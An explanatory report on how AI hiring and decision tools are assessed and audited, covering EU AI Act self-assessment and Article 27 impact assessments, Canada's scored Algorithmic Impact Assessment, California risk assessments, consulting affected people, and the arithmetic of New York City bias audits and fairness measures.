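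The register should also record dissent. In the example, the data scientist might have objected that the team chose 2% because it expected to achieve 2%. The head of compliance may have good reasons to overrule the objection, but should have to read it before signing and answer it in writing. Recording the objection also protects the data scientist if the tool later causes harm.

Research on how companies audit themselves mostly predates these duties. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji and colleagues, most of whom were at Google, proposed an internal audit in five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. They illustrated the method with hypothetical cases and did not measure whether it prevents harm. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners, who commonly described a lack of accountability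 and decisions made only in reaction to outside pressure.

Voluntary documentation has a similar weakness. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards, the short descriptions that developers post with models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and often left out limitations and evaluation results. This suggests that people describe what they built more readily than what might go wrong with it. However, many of these developers were not selling anything, so the study is only indirect evidence about companies under a legal duty.

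### What regulators can see afterwards

The main reply to the objection that companies assess their own tools is that national market surveillance authorities may check the assessments later. These authorities can demand the technical file and the training and test data. They can also get the source code if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. If a tool does not comply with the Act, they can order the developer to correct it or withdraw it from the market. They can also require action against a compliant tool that endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

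The European Union gave a different regulator, the European AI Office, sole responsibility for supervising a company that builds a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order access to the system. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company cooperate.

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking most duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower amount in each case.

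Inspectors also depend on what the developer wrote down. With the sound register entry, an inspector could repeat the gap test and compare the results. The weak entry contains no test, so the inspector would have to design one. A poor assessment therefore also slows the later check, although the poor file is itself grounds for action.

Developers must monitor their tools after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool can count. This system works better for lifts than for ranking tools, because everybody present knows when a lift door injures someone, but a rejected applicant sees one email and cannot tell that thousands of others with employment gaps got the same one. The developer will find the pattern only if its monitoring plan includes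 regular checks of the chain's records. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans, three months before the hiring duties begin.

Whether later inspection deters careless self-assessment depends on how often authorities inspect. If skipping a proper test saves a developer €200,000 and the likely fine is €2 million, the expected fine exceeds the saving only if the chance of being caught is above one in ten. Nobody knows what that chance will be, because authorities have not yet enforced the high-risk duties. Inspection also comes after the tool has been in use, so an order to fix a hiring tool in 2029 would not give a job to an applicant it wrongly ranked last in 2028.

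## Assessing effects on people, and involving them

A developer completes its conformity assessment before it knows most of the people its tool will affect. Suppose the supermarket chain uses the ranking tool at a city store, where 60 people apply, and at a new warehouse in a town that has just lost its factory, where 2,000 apply. Recruiters have time for 50 interviews at each site. The developer's technical file would be the same for both, but if the recruiters follow the list, 10 people miss an interview in the city and 1,950 in the town. Those in the town may also have no other large employer nearby, while those in the city can try the shop across the road.

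An impact assessment by the deployer should pick up such differences, because the deployer knows who applies, how its staff use the scores, and what happens to the people they turn away. The deployer also has options that the developer lacks. In the town, the chain could interview some low-scoring applicants at random or do without the tool.

Canada already requires such assessments from federal departments, and California began requiring them from businesses in January 2026. The EU's requirement takes effect in December 2027. Colorado passed a similar requirement but later repealed it.

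### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must assess any Annex III system before they first use it, except systems for critical infrastructure. Any organisation that uses AI for credit scoring, or to price life or health insurance, must assess those uses too.

The supermarket chain therefore has no duty under Article 27, but a city council that bought the same tool would. A private bank must assess its credit-scoring software but not the software that ranks its job applicants. The chain would probably still need a data protection impact assessment under the EU's general privacy law. A council that has already done one only needs to add whatever Article 27 requires that the assessment doesn't cover. In April 2026 the EU's data protection authorities published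 a draft template for these assessments (Liebermann, 2026, *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*).

An Article 27 assessment has six parts:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected in that setting
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account what the developer has disclosed
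- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

Apart from human oversight, this list contains little about prevention. A developer must first try to remove a risk through design, but Article 27 does not require a deployer to compare the tool with a safer alternative, or to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. A council could complete all six parts, predict that the tool would reject many carers, describe its complaints procedure, and still use it.

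The deployer sends its results to the national market surveillance authority on a template that the European AI Office must produce. The deployer can start using the system without the authority's approval. Public authorities must also enter a summary of their findings in the EU database when they register their use of the system. If circumstances change, the deployer updates the assessment.

In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the developer. This saves a small council from repeating a neighbouring council's good work. But it could defeat the purpose of the assessment, since the warehouse and the city store would look similar to anyone who compared only the software and the job title. A deployer that borrows an assessment should at least redo the parts on affected groups and risks, using its own numbers.

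Before the EU postponed the requirement, the Spanish consumer organisation CECU criticised its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025). Public bodies that want to begin early can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which the European civil-society group ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights wrote mainly for them. The guide divides the work into five phases and includes a questionnaire.

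### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada asks its departments for similar information but scores the answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before using such a system, a federal department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

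The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its impact and the data. Impact and data carry the most weight, with 52 and 55 points. The department's share of the 169 points determines its level:

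| Level | Share of risk points | Official description |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little to no impact |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate impact |
| III | 51–75% | High impact |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high impact |

A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, to learn which duties will apply, and again before the system goes live. They publish the second version in English and French on the government's open-data portal, and must review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

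The duties increase with the level. In the April 2023 version of the directive, a Level I system needs no peer review. From Level II up, the department must consult at least one qualified expert and publish the review, or a plain-language summary of it, before using the system. Level IV requires at least two experts. The department chooses the expert, who can be an official, an academic, a researcher at a non-governmental organisation or a contracted vendor. It can also meet the duty by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

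The step from Level II to Level III matters most to the people affected. At Levels I and II, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At Level III, a person must make the final decision, staff must take training courses, and the department's most senior official must approve the system. Level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

### How answers become a level

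Suppose a Canadian department wants to use the ranking tool to recruit clerks. Two officials fill in the questionnaire separately. The points below are invented, and the real questionnaire breaks each area into weighted questions.

| Area | Maximum | Cautious official | Optimistic official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Decision | 8 | 4 | 4 |
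| Impact | 52 | 30 | 24 |
| Data | 55 | 27 | 27 |
| **Total** | **169** | **92** | **83** |
| **Share of maximum** | | **54%** | **49%** |
| **Level** | | **III** | **II** |

The optimistic official has not lied. She accepted the developer's statement that the tool's scores are easy to explain, which took three points off her assessment. She also described a lost interview as a brief and reversible harm, because the applicant can apply again next year, and this took off another six. The nine-point reduction removes the requirement that a person make the final decision.

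The cautious official could reach Level II without changing any of his answers about risk. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80%, it deducts 15% from his 92 risk points, which leaves 78.2, or 46% of the maximum. With 61 mitigation points, it would deduct nothing and the system would stay at Level III. With the deduction, a system can score as many as 99 risk points, nearly 59% of the maximum, and still count as "moderate".

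Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn 67 points, or 87%, and claim the whole deduction.

The treatment of missing information is harder to defend. Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a department that never asked the developer where the training data came from could end up with a lower risk score than one that asked and found a problem.

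A fixed score still has advantages over free text. Outsiders can use it to compare departments, and it automatically attaches duties to the result, which Article 27 does not do. The simplest fix would be to assign the highest score to unknown answers to risk questions, giving departments a reason to find out.

### California's risk assessments

California Privacy Protection Agency regulations, in effect since 1 January 2026, require businesses to do a risk assessment when they process personal information in ways that pose a significant risk to privacy. One of these is using automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in a significant decision about someone, such as hiring or lending. If the supermarket chain operated in California and its recruiters simply followed the ranking, it would probably need an assessment, although Article 27 would not apply to it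 in Europe.

The business documents its purpose, the data it uses, the benefits, the harms and its safeguards, then records whether it will go ahead with the processing. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing when the risks to consumers' privacy outweigh the benefits. But the business itself weighs the risks against the benefits, and it may receive most of those benefits.

A business must complete the assessment before a new activity begins, review it at least every three years, and update it within 45 days of a material change. For activities already under way when the rules took effect, it has until the end of 2027. From April 2028, businesses must send the agency summary information, such as how many assessments they have done, with a statement signed by an executive. The agency or the state's attorney general can demand the full documents, but businesses don't have to publish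 them, so an applicant in California will usually have less to read than someone applying for a Canadian visa.

### What completed assessments contain

Most of the evidence comes from Canada, because it publishes its assessments. *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* (Borthwick, 2021) reports that departments had submitted only one by February 2021. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) counted 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them for immigration systems.

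By then, outside researchers had built a register that listed 303 uses of AI in government, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. The government's own register of assessments had 18 entries, as CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported. The directive covers only software that makes or supports decisions about people, so the difference doesn't mean that departments skipped 285 assessments.

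It is unclear how many impact assessments departments skipped, even though the government now publishes a register of its AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in the register's first edition, from November 2025. It found that departments use 86% of the systems internally, for efficiency, and that about 21% use personal information. But 24% of the entries do not specify what data the system uses, and only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear. While the register was still being planned, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa suggested in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that entries link to their impact assessments where these exist. Readers could then list the decision-making systems that had no assessment.

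The published assessments are often unspecific. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examines one for a tool that reads and assesses employee reviews. It criticises the opening yes/no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision are very high, for leaving no room for explanation. The questions on training data cover only its general type. The completed form contains little about why the tool might produce undesirable effects, so somebody who wanted to fix the tool would not know where to start.

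*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely a system that sorts applications for Canadian visitor visas by complexity and automatically approves the eligibility of some applicants. It compares the immigration department's assessment and the peer review by Canada's National Research Council with 3,227 posts from five immigration forums on Reddit. The department had placed the system at Level II and rated its effects on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", reasoning that the system only sorts applications and makes positive decisions, while officers make all refusals. Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long written answer. The department reported tests for bias and records of when officers overrode the system, but many of these materials are not public.

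The applicants had other concerns. They compared waiting times and tried to work out from each other's refusals how much money was enough. One had a job offer with a deadline. Another, who was pregnant, wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that a second refusal would count against them later. A delay the department might record as temporary could make a visit pointless.

This comparison is limited because only about 5% of the posts fell into the groups specific to visitor visas, and people who post on a forum may have worse experiences than those who don't. The posts also cannot show that the sorting system caused any delay or refusal. The study is good evidence that the assessment left out effects that matter to applicants, but weak evidence of how common those effects are.

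None of this shows whether impact assessments stop bad systems. Canada's publication rule makes this hard to determine, because departments publish the final version just before a system goes live. If an official abandoned a plan after seeing the first score, no assessment would appear on the portal. If a department redesigned a system between the first and final assessments, the public would see only the better version. Publishing both versions would reveal these redesigns, and a yearly list of abandoned projects would show which plans were dropped.

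Studies that follow an assessment as it is carried out are rarer and smaller. Over 2023 and 2024, Dutch government bodies applied a fundamental rights assessment to 15 of their algorithms in a pilot that Utrecht University helped to run. The resulting report offers practical tips and recommendations, but the university had also developed the method, so the pilot is more useful as a guide to doing such an assessment than as proof that it prevents harm. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried their own method for outside assessors on two systems, one of which allocates housing assistance for a public agency. They report that it found problems specific to each system, and describe this as early evidence. Their method includes interviews with affected communities, whom they say many existing tools overlook.

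### Involving the people affected

An organisation informs people when it tells them about a system. It consults them when it asks for their views while it can still change its plans. It shares the decision when it cannot go ahead on some point without their agreement. Organisations often describe all three as "engagement", so anyone reading an assessment should check what the participants could change.

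Suppose the city council plans to use the ranking tool to hire care assistants. To decide whom to approach, it can start with the assessment's list of affected groups. It should look first for people who would lose most if the tool were wrong, such as disabled applicants, carers returning to work, and people with foreign qualifications. Its existing care assistants would be easier to recruit, but they were all hired, and somebody who gave up halfway through the questionnaire knows more about what is wrong with it. Job centres and disability organisations can help find such people, and can speak for those who don't want a possible employer to know that they complained.

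How much participants can influence depends on when the council meets them. The council should hold a first meeting before it signs the contract, when it can still choose another tool or none. It should hold a second after the tests but before the tool is used on real applicants, and a third after some months of use, when it has records of who got interviews. If the only meeting takes place after the purchase, participants can discuss little more than the wording of the notice.

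Participants also need something specific to react to, because people who know only that the council "is considering AI" will give their opinion of AI in general rather than of this system. The council should let them fill in the questionnaire themselves, and explain in plain language which information affects the score, how the tests came out for different groups, and what share of applications no recruiter will read. It should also say which choices remain open.

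The council should pay participants for their time, as it pays its lawyers and consultants, and should cover preparation, travel and childcare. The rate should not depend on what they say. It also helps if the money comes from outside the budget of the team that wants to buy the tool.

Consultation should be judged mainly by how the council handles objections. If a disability organisation warns that the questionnaire's time limit will exclude people who use screen readers, a named official should answer in writing before the council decides. The council might remove the limit, test the questionnaire with 20 screen-reader users, or explain why it will do neither, but it should not merely acknowledge the concern. If the organisation still disagrees, the council should include the objection in the file it sends to the authority.

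Canada's immigration department did something similar with expert advice. In the visa case that Das and colleagues studied, the National Research Council recommended experimenting with more complex models. The department kept its simpler decision tree, a model that works like a flow chart, because the alternatives would have been harder to explain. Readers can see the advice and the reason for rejecting it, even if they disagree with the choice. The department could respond to applicants' suggestions in the same way.

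Sharing a decision makes most sense when the facts are settled and the disagreement is about values. In the earlier example, version A of the tool wasted fewer interviews and version B missed fewer good applicants. The developer's engineers have no special authority to choose between them. The council could let a panel that includes applicants' representatives choose, within the limits of the council's budget. The council would remain legally responsible for the result, and the panel's agreement would not waive anyone else's right to sue.

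### What the law requires

None of the three assessment procedures gives affected people a share in the decision, and most of the duties amount to informing them.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act does not require a deployer to consult anyone. Recital 96, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says only that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil-society organisations where appropriate. Recitals explain a law but impose no duties. The Act does require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers to tell people when an Annex III system helps to make a decision about them. EU privacy law comes closest to requiring consultation. An organisation that carries out a data protection impact assessment must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives where it judges this "appropriate",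 though it may protect commercial and public interests when doing so.

Canadian departments must consult their own lawyers and, from Level II, an expert reviewer. They must also post a notice that an automated system is involved. In the questionnaire, a department reports whom else it consulted, at what stage, whether this raised concerns, and how it will deal with them, but it can truthfully answer that it consulted nobody outside. California requires a business to include the employees whose work involves the processing. The business may, but need not, include consumers or groups that represent them.

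Some governments have no established way to receive objections. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's use of AI in 2026. The city did some of its risk assessments voluntarily and had no formal process for public concerns, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city must now set up an office to evaluate its algorithms and create a process for complaints. The office was due by June 2026, but later that summer the city had announced only that it had budgeted for six posts.

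### Does participation help?

The best argument for participation is that affected people notice things that assessors don't. In the Canadian visa case, the department reported consulting academics, the federal privacy commissioner's office and immigration lawyers. These are sensible choices, and the lawyers would certainly have known about refusals. But an applicant would have been more likely to mention a job offer that expired during a delay, and the department could easily have asked a few dozen applicants how delays had affected them.

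Outsiders also challenge a system's purpose, which technical tests don't examine. San José, California, ran a pilot in which companies trained software to detect objects in images of its streets. The objects included potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people lived in, according to *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, from the research institute Data & Society. A local campaign group called the pilot dystopian. Engineers could measure how accurately the software recognised a tent, but better accuracy would only have strengthened this objection. The city's privacy office had anticipated such concerns and was already working with Data & Society on an assessment through which community organisations could respond to the pilot and inform its scope.

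The argument against consultation is that its results are often not visible. The immigration department consulted several outside groups and still rated the effects on rights as minimal. That rating may have been right, since the system cannot refuse anyone. But a reader of the published form can't tell whether any consultee disagreed, or whether the department changed anything in response. An organisation can then cite the consultation as a sign of approval, which leaves participants worse off than if they had not taken part. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) lists "harms and redress" as a component of an impact assessment, separate from the impacts themselves. An assessor can use this component to check a consultation, by asking which harms participants reported and what remedy each one led to.

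On this evidence, participation is better at finding problems than at getting them fixed. An organisation that will not commit to written answers should call its meetings information sessions rather than participation.

### Cost, representativeness and confidentiality

Participation need not be expensive for the council's tool, though companies and public bodies object that it is in general. Paying twelve people €30 an hour for nine hours each, including preparation and three meetings, would cost €3,240. A facilitator, travel and childcare might bring the total to €10,000. That is little for a city that will rank thousands of applicants, though it is a lot for a village that hires two people a year. Councils that buy the same tool could share a panel for questions about the tool itself, and ask local people only about local conditions. Delay is often a bigger problem than expense, which is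 another reason to begin before the contract.

The council can discover a hazard from one person who has experienced it, so the objection about representativeness often doesn't apply. Twelve people cannot show what proportion of applicants a time limit excludes, and the most vocal of them may have an unusual problem, but the council can measure how common a hazard is with its own records or a test, as the developer did with employment gaps. Representativeness matters much more when participants share a decision, because the decision then binds people who are absent. In that case the council should select the panel openly and by a stated method, and should not let the panel give up the interests of a group that has no member on it.

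Confidentiality is sometimes an obstacle. A developer may not want competitors to see its model, and a visa office may fear that applicants will tailor their documents to a published rule. However, most participants need to know what information the tool uses, what it does with that information, and how often it is wrong, and have no use for its source code. If someone does need to inspect the tool itself, a buyer can secure access in the contract. Canada's directive requires departments that use proprietary software to keep the right to test it and, when necessary, to authorise outsiders to review it. If publishing the details would help people to cheat, the organisation can show them to a few representatives under a duty of confidence and publish the representatives' conclusions. It should describe what it withheld and why, since a company that keeps its error rates secret is usually protecting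 itself from its customers rather than its competitors.

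## Calculating a bias audit

The assessments described so far mostly let the assessor choose what to calculate, but New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, prescribes the calculations. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion needs a bias audit from the past year, in which an independent auditor calculates how the tool's results differ by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit. The arithmetic is easy to do by hand, but the auditor first has to make several choices that can change the result completely.

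### The basic formulas

New York treats tools that select applicants differently from tools that score them. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, set out the three quantities that an auditor calculates:

- **Selection rate**, for tools that select: the number of people in a group whom the tool selects, divided by the number in that group who applied.
- **Scoring rate**, for tools that score: the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample, which is the score that half of all applicants exceed.
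- **Impact ratio**: a group's selection or scoring rate, divided by the rate of the most selected group.

Suppose 1,000 men apply and the tool selects 500, while 800 women apply and it selects 352. The men's selection rate is 0.50 and the women's is 0.44. The men have the higher rate, so their impact ratio is 1, and the women's is 0.44 ÷ 0.50, or 0.88.

The auditor repeats the calculation for each race or ethnicity. The auditor also does it for each combination of sex and race, because the ratios for sex or race alone can miss differences between these smaller groups. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the tool selects 40 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. It selects half the men, half the women, half the white applicants and half the Black applicants, so every ratio for sex or race alone is 1. But Black women and white men each have a ratio of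 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67.

New York takes its categories from the EEO-1 report, a form on which large American employers count their staff by race and sex. In July 2026, the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, proposed abolishing the form. It voted to do so in December, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The city may therefore have to define the categories itself.

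### The four-fifths rule

Auditors often compare impact ratios with 0.8. This threshold comes from 1978 federal guidelines, under which agencies would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio of 0.88 is above the threshold.

The four-fifths rule is "merely a rule of thumb", in the EEOC's words, and not the legal test of discrimination. That test goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) summarises. An employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a minority, regardless of intent, but it can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The ratio alone therefore doesn't settle whether a practice is discriminatory, whether it is 0.7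 or 0.9. New York's law sets no minimum ratio.

The rule has also lost much of its official backing. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the law. The Labor Department has since repealed its copy of them, HR Daily Advisor reports, and the EEOC planned to withdraw most of its own by January 2027. The opinion does not change the statute or end claims by private individuals or under state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. Employers therefore still have reason to calculate the ratio, but an auditor who uses 0.8 as a pass mark should explain why.

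### Applicants of unknown sex

Suppose another 200 people applied without stating their sex. New York's auditors must report that number but leave those applicants out of the ratios. The auditors also may not guess an applicant's sex or race from other information, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024).

Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far the missing applicants could move the result. They suppose that all of them belong to one group. If *a* is the number of known applicants in that group, *s* the number the tool selected and *x* the number of people with missing data, the group's true selection rate lies between

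*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*), if the tool rejected all the missing applicants, and

(*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*), if it selected them all.

This gives a rate for women between 352 ÷ 1,000 = 0.352 and 552 ÷ 1,000 = 0.552. Dividing both by the men's rate of 0.50 gives an impact ratio between about 0.70 and 1.10. The published 0.88 is therefore compatible with both a clear failure of the four-fifths rule and women having a higher rate than men.

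These bounds are deliberately extreme. If the missing applicants had the same mix of men and women as the others, about 89 of them would be women, and the range would narrow to between 0.79 and 0.99.

The auditor can often learn more, because the employer knows how many of the 200 the tool selected. Suppose it selected 90. If all 200 were women, women's ratio would still be 0.88. It would fall to 0.71 only if all 90 selected applicants were men and all 110 rejected applicants were women, which is hard to believe. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate the selection rate of people with missing data, which takes very little work.

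### Where the employer draws the line

The supermarket chain's ranking tool is a scoring tool, so a New York auditor would count how many men and women score above the median. But the chain's recruiters stop when their interview slots are full, not at the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply:

| Applicants who get an interview | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 (above the median) | 520 | 480 | 0.92 |
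| Top 500 | 285 | 215 | 0.75 |
| Top 200 | 130 | 70 | 0.54 |

The auditor would publish 0.92. But if the chain has 200 interview slots, women are about half as likely as men to get one.

This can happen when men and women have similar typical scores but the men's scores are more spread out, so men are overrepresented at both ends of the list. A small gap in average scores has a milder effect. If men's and women's scores followed bell curves with equal spread, a gap that produced 0.92 at the median would produce about 0.84 in the top 200.

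A developer that sells the tool to many employers can't know what cutoff score each will use. Gerchick and colleagues therefore want auditors to measure disparities at every point in the distribution of scores. An employer could then look up the results for its own cutoff.

The auditor must also decide which outcome counts as favourable. In the top 200, the women's ratio for selection is 0.54. The rejection rates are 87% for men and 93% for women, and their ratio is 0.94, which would make the difference look much smaller. For some tools, being selected is the unfavourable outcome. Two of the tools in the New York audits flagged applicants for suspected cheating, so Gerchick and colleagues left them out of their analysis of impact ratios.

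### Small groups and chance

Suppose a single store receives applications from 20 men and 10 women, and the tool selects 10 men and 3 women. The women's ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. If the tool had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.8, which is the threshold. If the store had chosen 13 applicants at random, three or fewer would have been women about one time in four, so the low ratio is weak evidence against the tool, though it is a reason to collect more data.

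Conversely, a tool can pass the four-fifths rule even when a large sample gives strong evidence of a difference between groups. In the first example, with 1,000 men and 800 women, the ratio of 0.88 passes, but chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. The tool almost certainly favours men to some degree, and the auditor should report this as well as the pass.

New York allows an auditor to use artificial "test data" if there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, but it doesn't define that phrase. Cen and Alur explain that this is a problem because a significance test checks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject a presumption. If the auditor presumes that the tool complies, only evidence of bias can be significant, so an auditor could collect data forever on an unbiased tool without getting a "significant" result.

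The choice of presumption also affects how much data employers hand over. An employer whose tool is presumed to comply benefits from providing little data, because the auditor will then struggle to prove otherwise. The store with 30 applicants would pass. If the auditor presumes the opposite, the employer has to supply enough data to show that the difference between groups is small. This is more useful for applicants but hard on small employers, which could fail the audit because few people apply to them.

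Auditors in New York may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) compares this threshold with census figures. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women make up about 0.02% of the city's population. Even the city's almost 130,000 women of two or more races fall just below 2%. The two researchers, whose firm Eticas sells bias audits, would abolish the exclusion. Requiring a ratio for every group would go too far, because a ratio based on three applicants is nearly meaningless. But an auditor could publish the counts for small groups without a ratio, and combine several years of data until there are enough people to calculate one.

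### What 116 published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected the bias audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They knew of no public register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the audits. They searched employers' careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies, and when an auditor's website led them to one audit, they searched that site for others. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the team archived copies. They dropped one report that disappeared before they could verify it. That left 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one position in a report as one audit.

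In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. An auditor may calculate more than a dozen ratios, some of them for very small groups, and each additional ratio makes it more likely that at least one falls below 0.8 by chance, so the 53% figure doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate. When the researchers counted each breakdown separately, such as the results by race for one tool, 23% contained a low ratio. In 41% of those cases, a group of non-White applicants had a rate below four-fifths of the White rate. The others showed no clear pattern.

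Missing data were a bigger problem. Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several, far more applicants lacked this information than provided it. Using the extreme bounds described above, the researchers found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% if applicants with missing data had the same demographic mix as the others. These figures indicate how many of the published ratios are too uncertain to rule out a failure of the four-fifths rule, not how many tools fail it.

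Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. But the law allows auditors to pool records from several employers. Suppose one employer's tool selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, while another's selects 50 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women. The second employer's own ratio is 0.4, but the pooled ratio is 0.94, and both employers can publish it. Readers often couldn't tell how many of the applicants had applied to the employer that posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to share some results, so the 116 audits can't be treated as independent evidence.

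Another 16% of the reports used test data, and the researchers could not identify the data source for the remaining 9%. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores produce ratios near 1 for any large group, so such an audit does not test the hiring tool. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate.

An impact ratio should never exceed 1, because the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Most of these came from one auditing firm, whose way of combining data sometimes made a different group the point of comparison. In some audits, the published selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table.

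Two of the study's six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code, so critics can check the counts. The study's main limitation is that it covers only the audits the team found, and employers that hide or skip their audits may have worse tools.

### Why one measure of fairness can rule out another

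An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from each group. It doesn't measure whether the tool selects the right people, so a tool that picked applicants at random would have excellent ratios. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino note that this omission makes the ratio practical, because an auditor can calculate it without knowing who would have done the job well.

Two other measures take job performance into account. A tool has equal error rates if it rejects the same share of good workers in each group and selects the same share of weak ones. It is calibrated if selected applicants from every group are equally likely to be good workers, and the same is true of rejected applicants.

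All three measures sound reasonable, but a tool often can't satisfy them together. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 50 would be good workers, and in group B, 20 would. Each column below describes a tool that satisfies one measure, with the figure for group A first:

| | Equal selection rates | Equal error rates | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants selected | 40% / 40% | 50% / 32% | 60% / 20% |
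| Good workers rejected | 30% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 4% / 20% |
| Weak workers selected | 10% / 30% | 20% / 20% | 24% / 5% |
| Good workers among those selected | 88% / 40% | 80% / 50% | 80% / 80% |
| Group B's impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.33 |

The conflict follows from the arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of good workers in a group, *t* the share of good workers that the tool selects, and *f* the share of weak workers that it selects. The group's selection rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap between their selection rates is the difference in *p* multiplied by (*t* − *f*). In the middle column, that is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the groups have equal shares of good workers, or if the tool is useless because it selects good and weak workers equally often.

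Among the people selected, the share of good workers is *pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If error rates are equal, this share is higher in the group with the larger proportion of good workers, unless the tool never selects a weak worker. A perfect tool would therefore have equal error rates and be calibrated, but it would select 50% of group A and 20% of group B, giving an impact ratio of 0.4. A tool can satisfy all three measures at once only if the two groups have the same proportion of good workers.

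This does not show that group B's low ratio is justified. For the ranking tool, a "good" worker is one whom managers rated highly. If managers underrated group B, the 20 in the example might really be 40, and a tool that appeared calibrated would repeat the managers' mistake. An auditor should always report the impact ratio, because it doesn't depend on those ratings. Error rates are worth adding if the employer has better evidence, such as interviews with a random sample of low-scoring applicants. An auditor who calls a tool "fair" should specify which measure it satisfied.

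### What the auditor must record

Many of the New York reports lacked basic information. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job, and in 86% they could not identify the date the employer first used the tool. Without a version number, they also couldn't tell whether a change in the ratios between 2023 and 2024 came from the tool or from the applicants.

For a second auditor to repeat the calculation, the first needs to record:

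- the tool's name and version, the jobs it was used for, and any changes to it during the audit period
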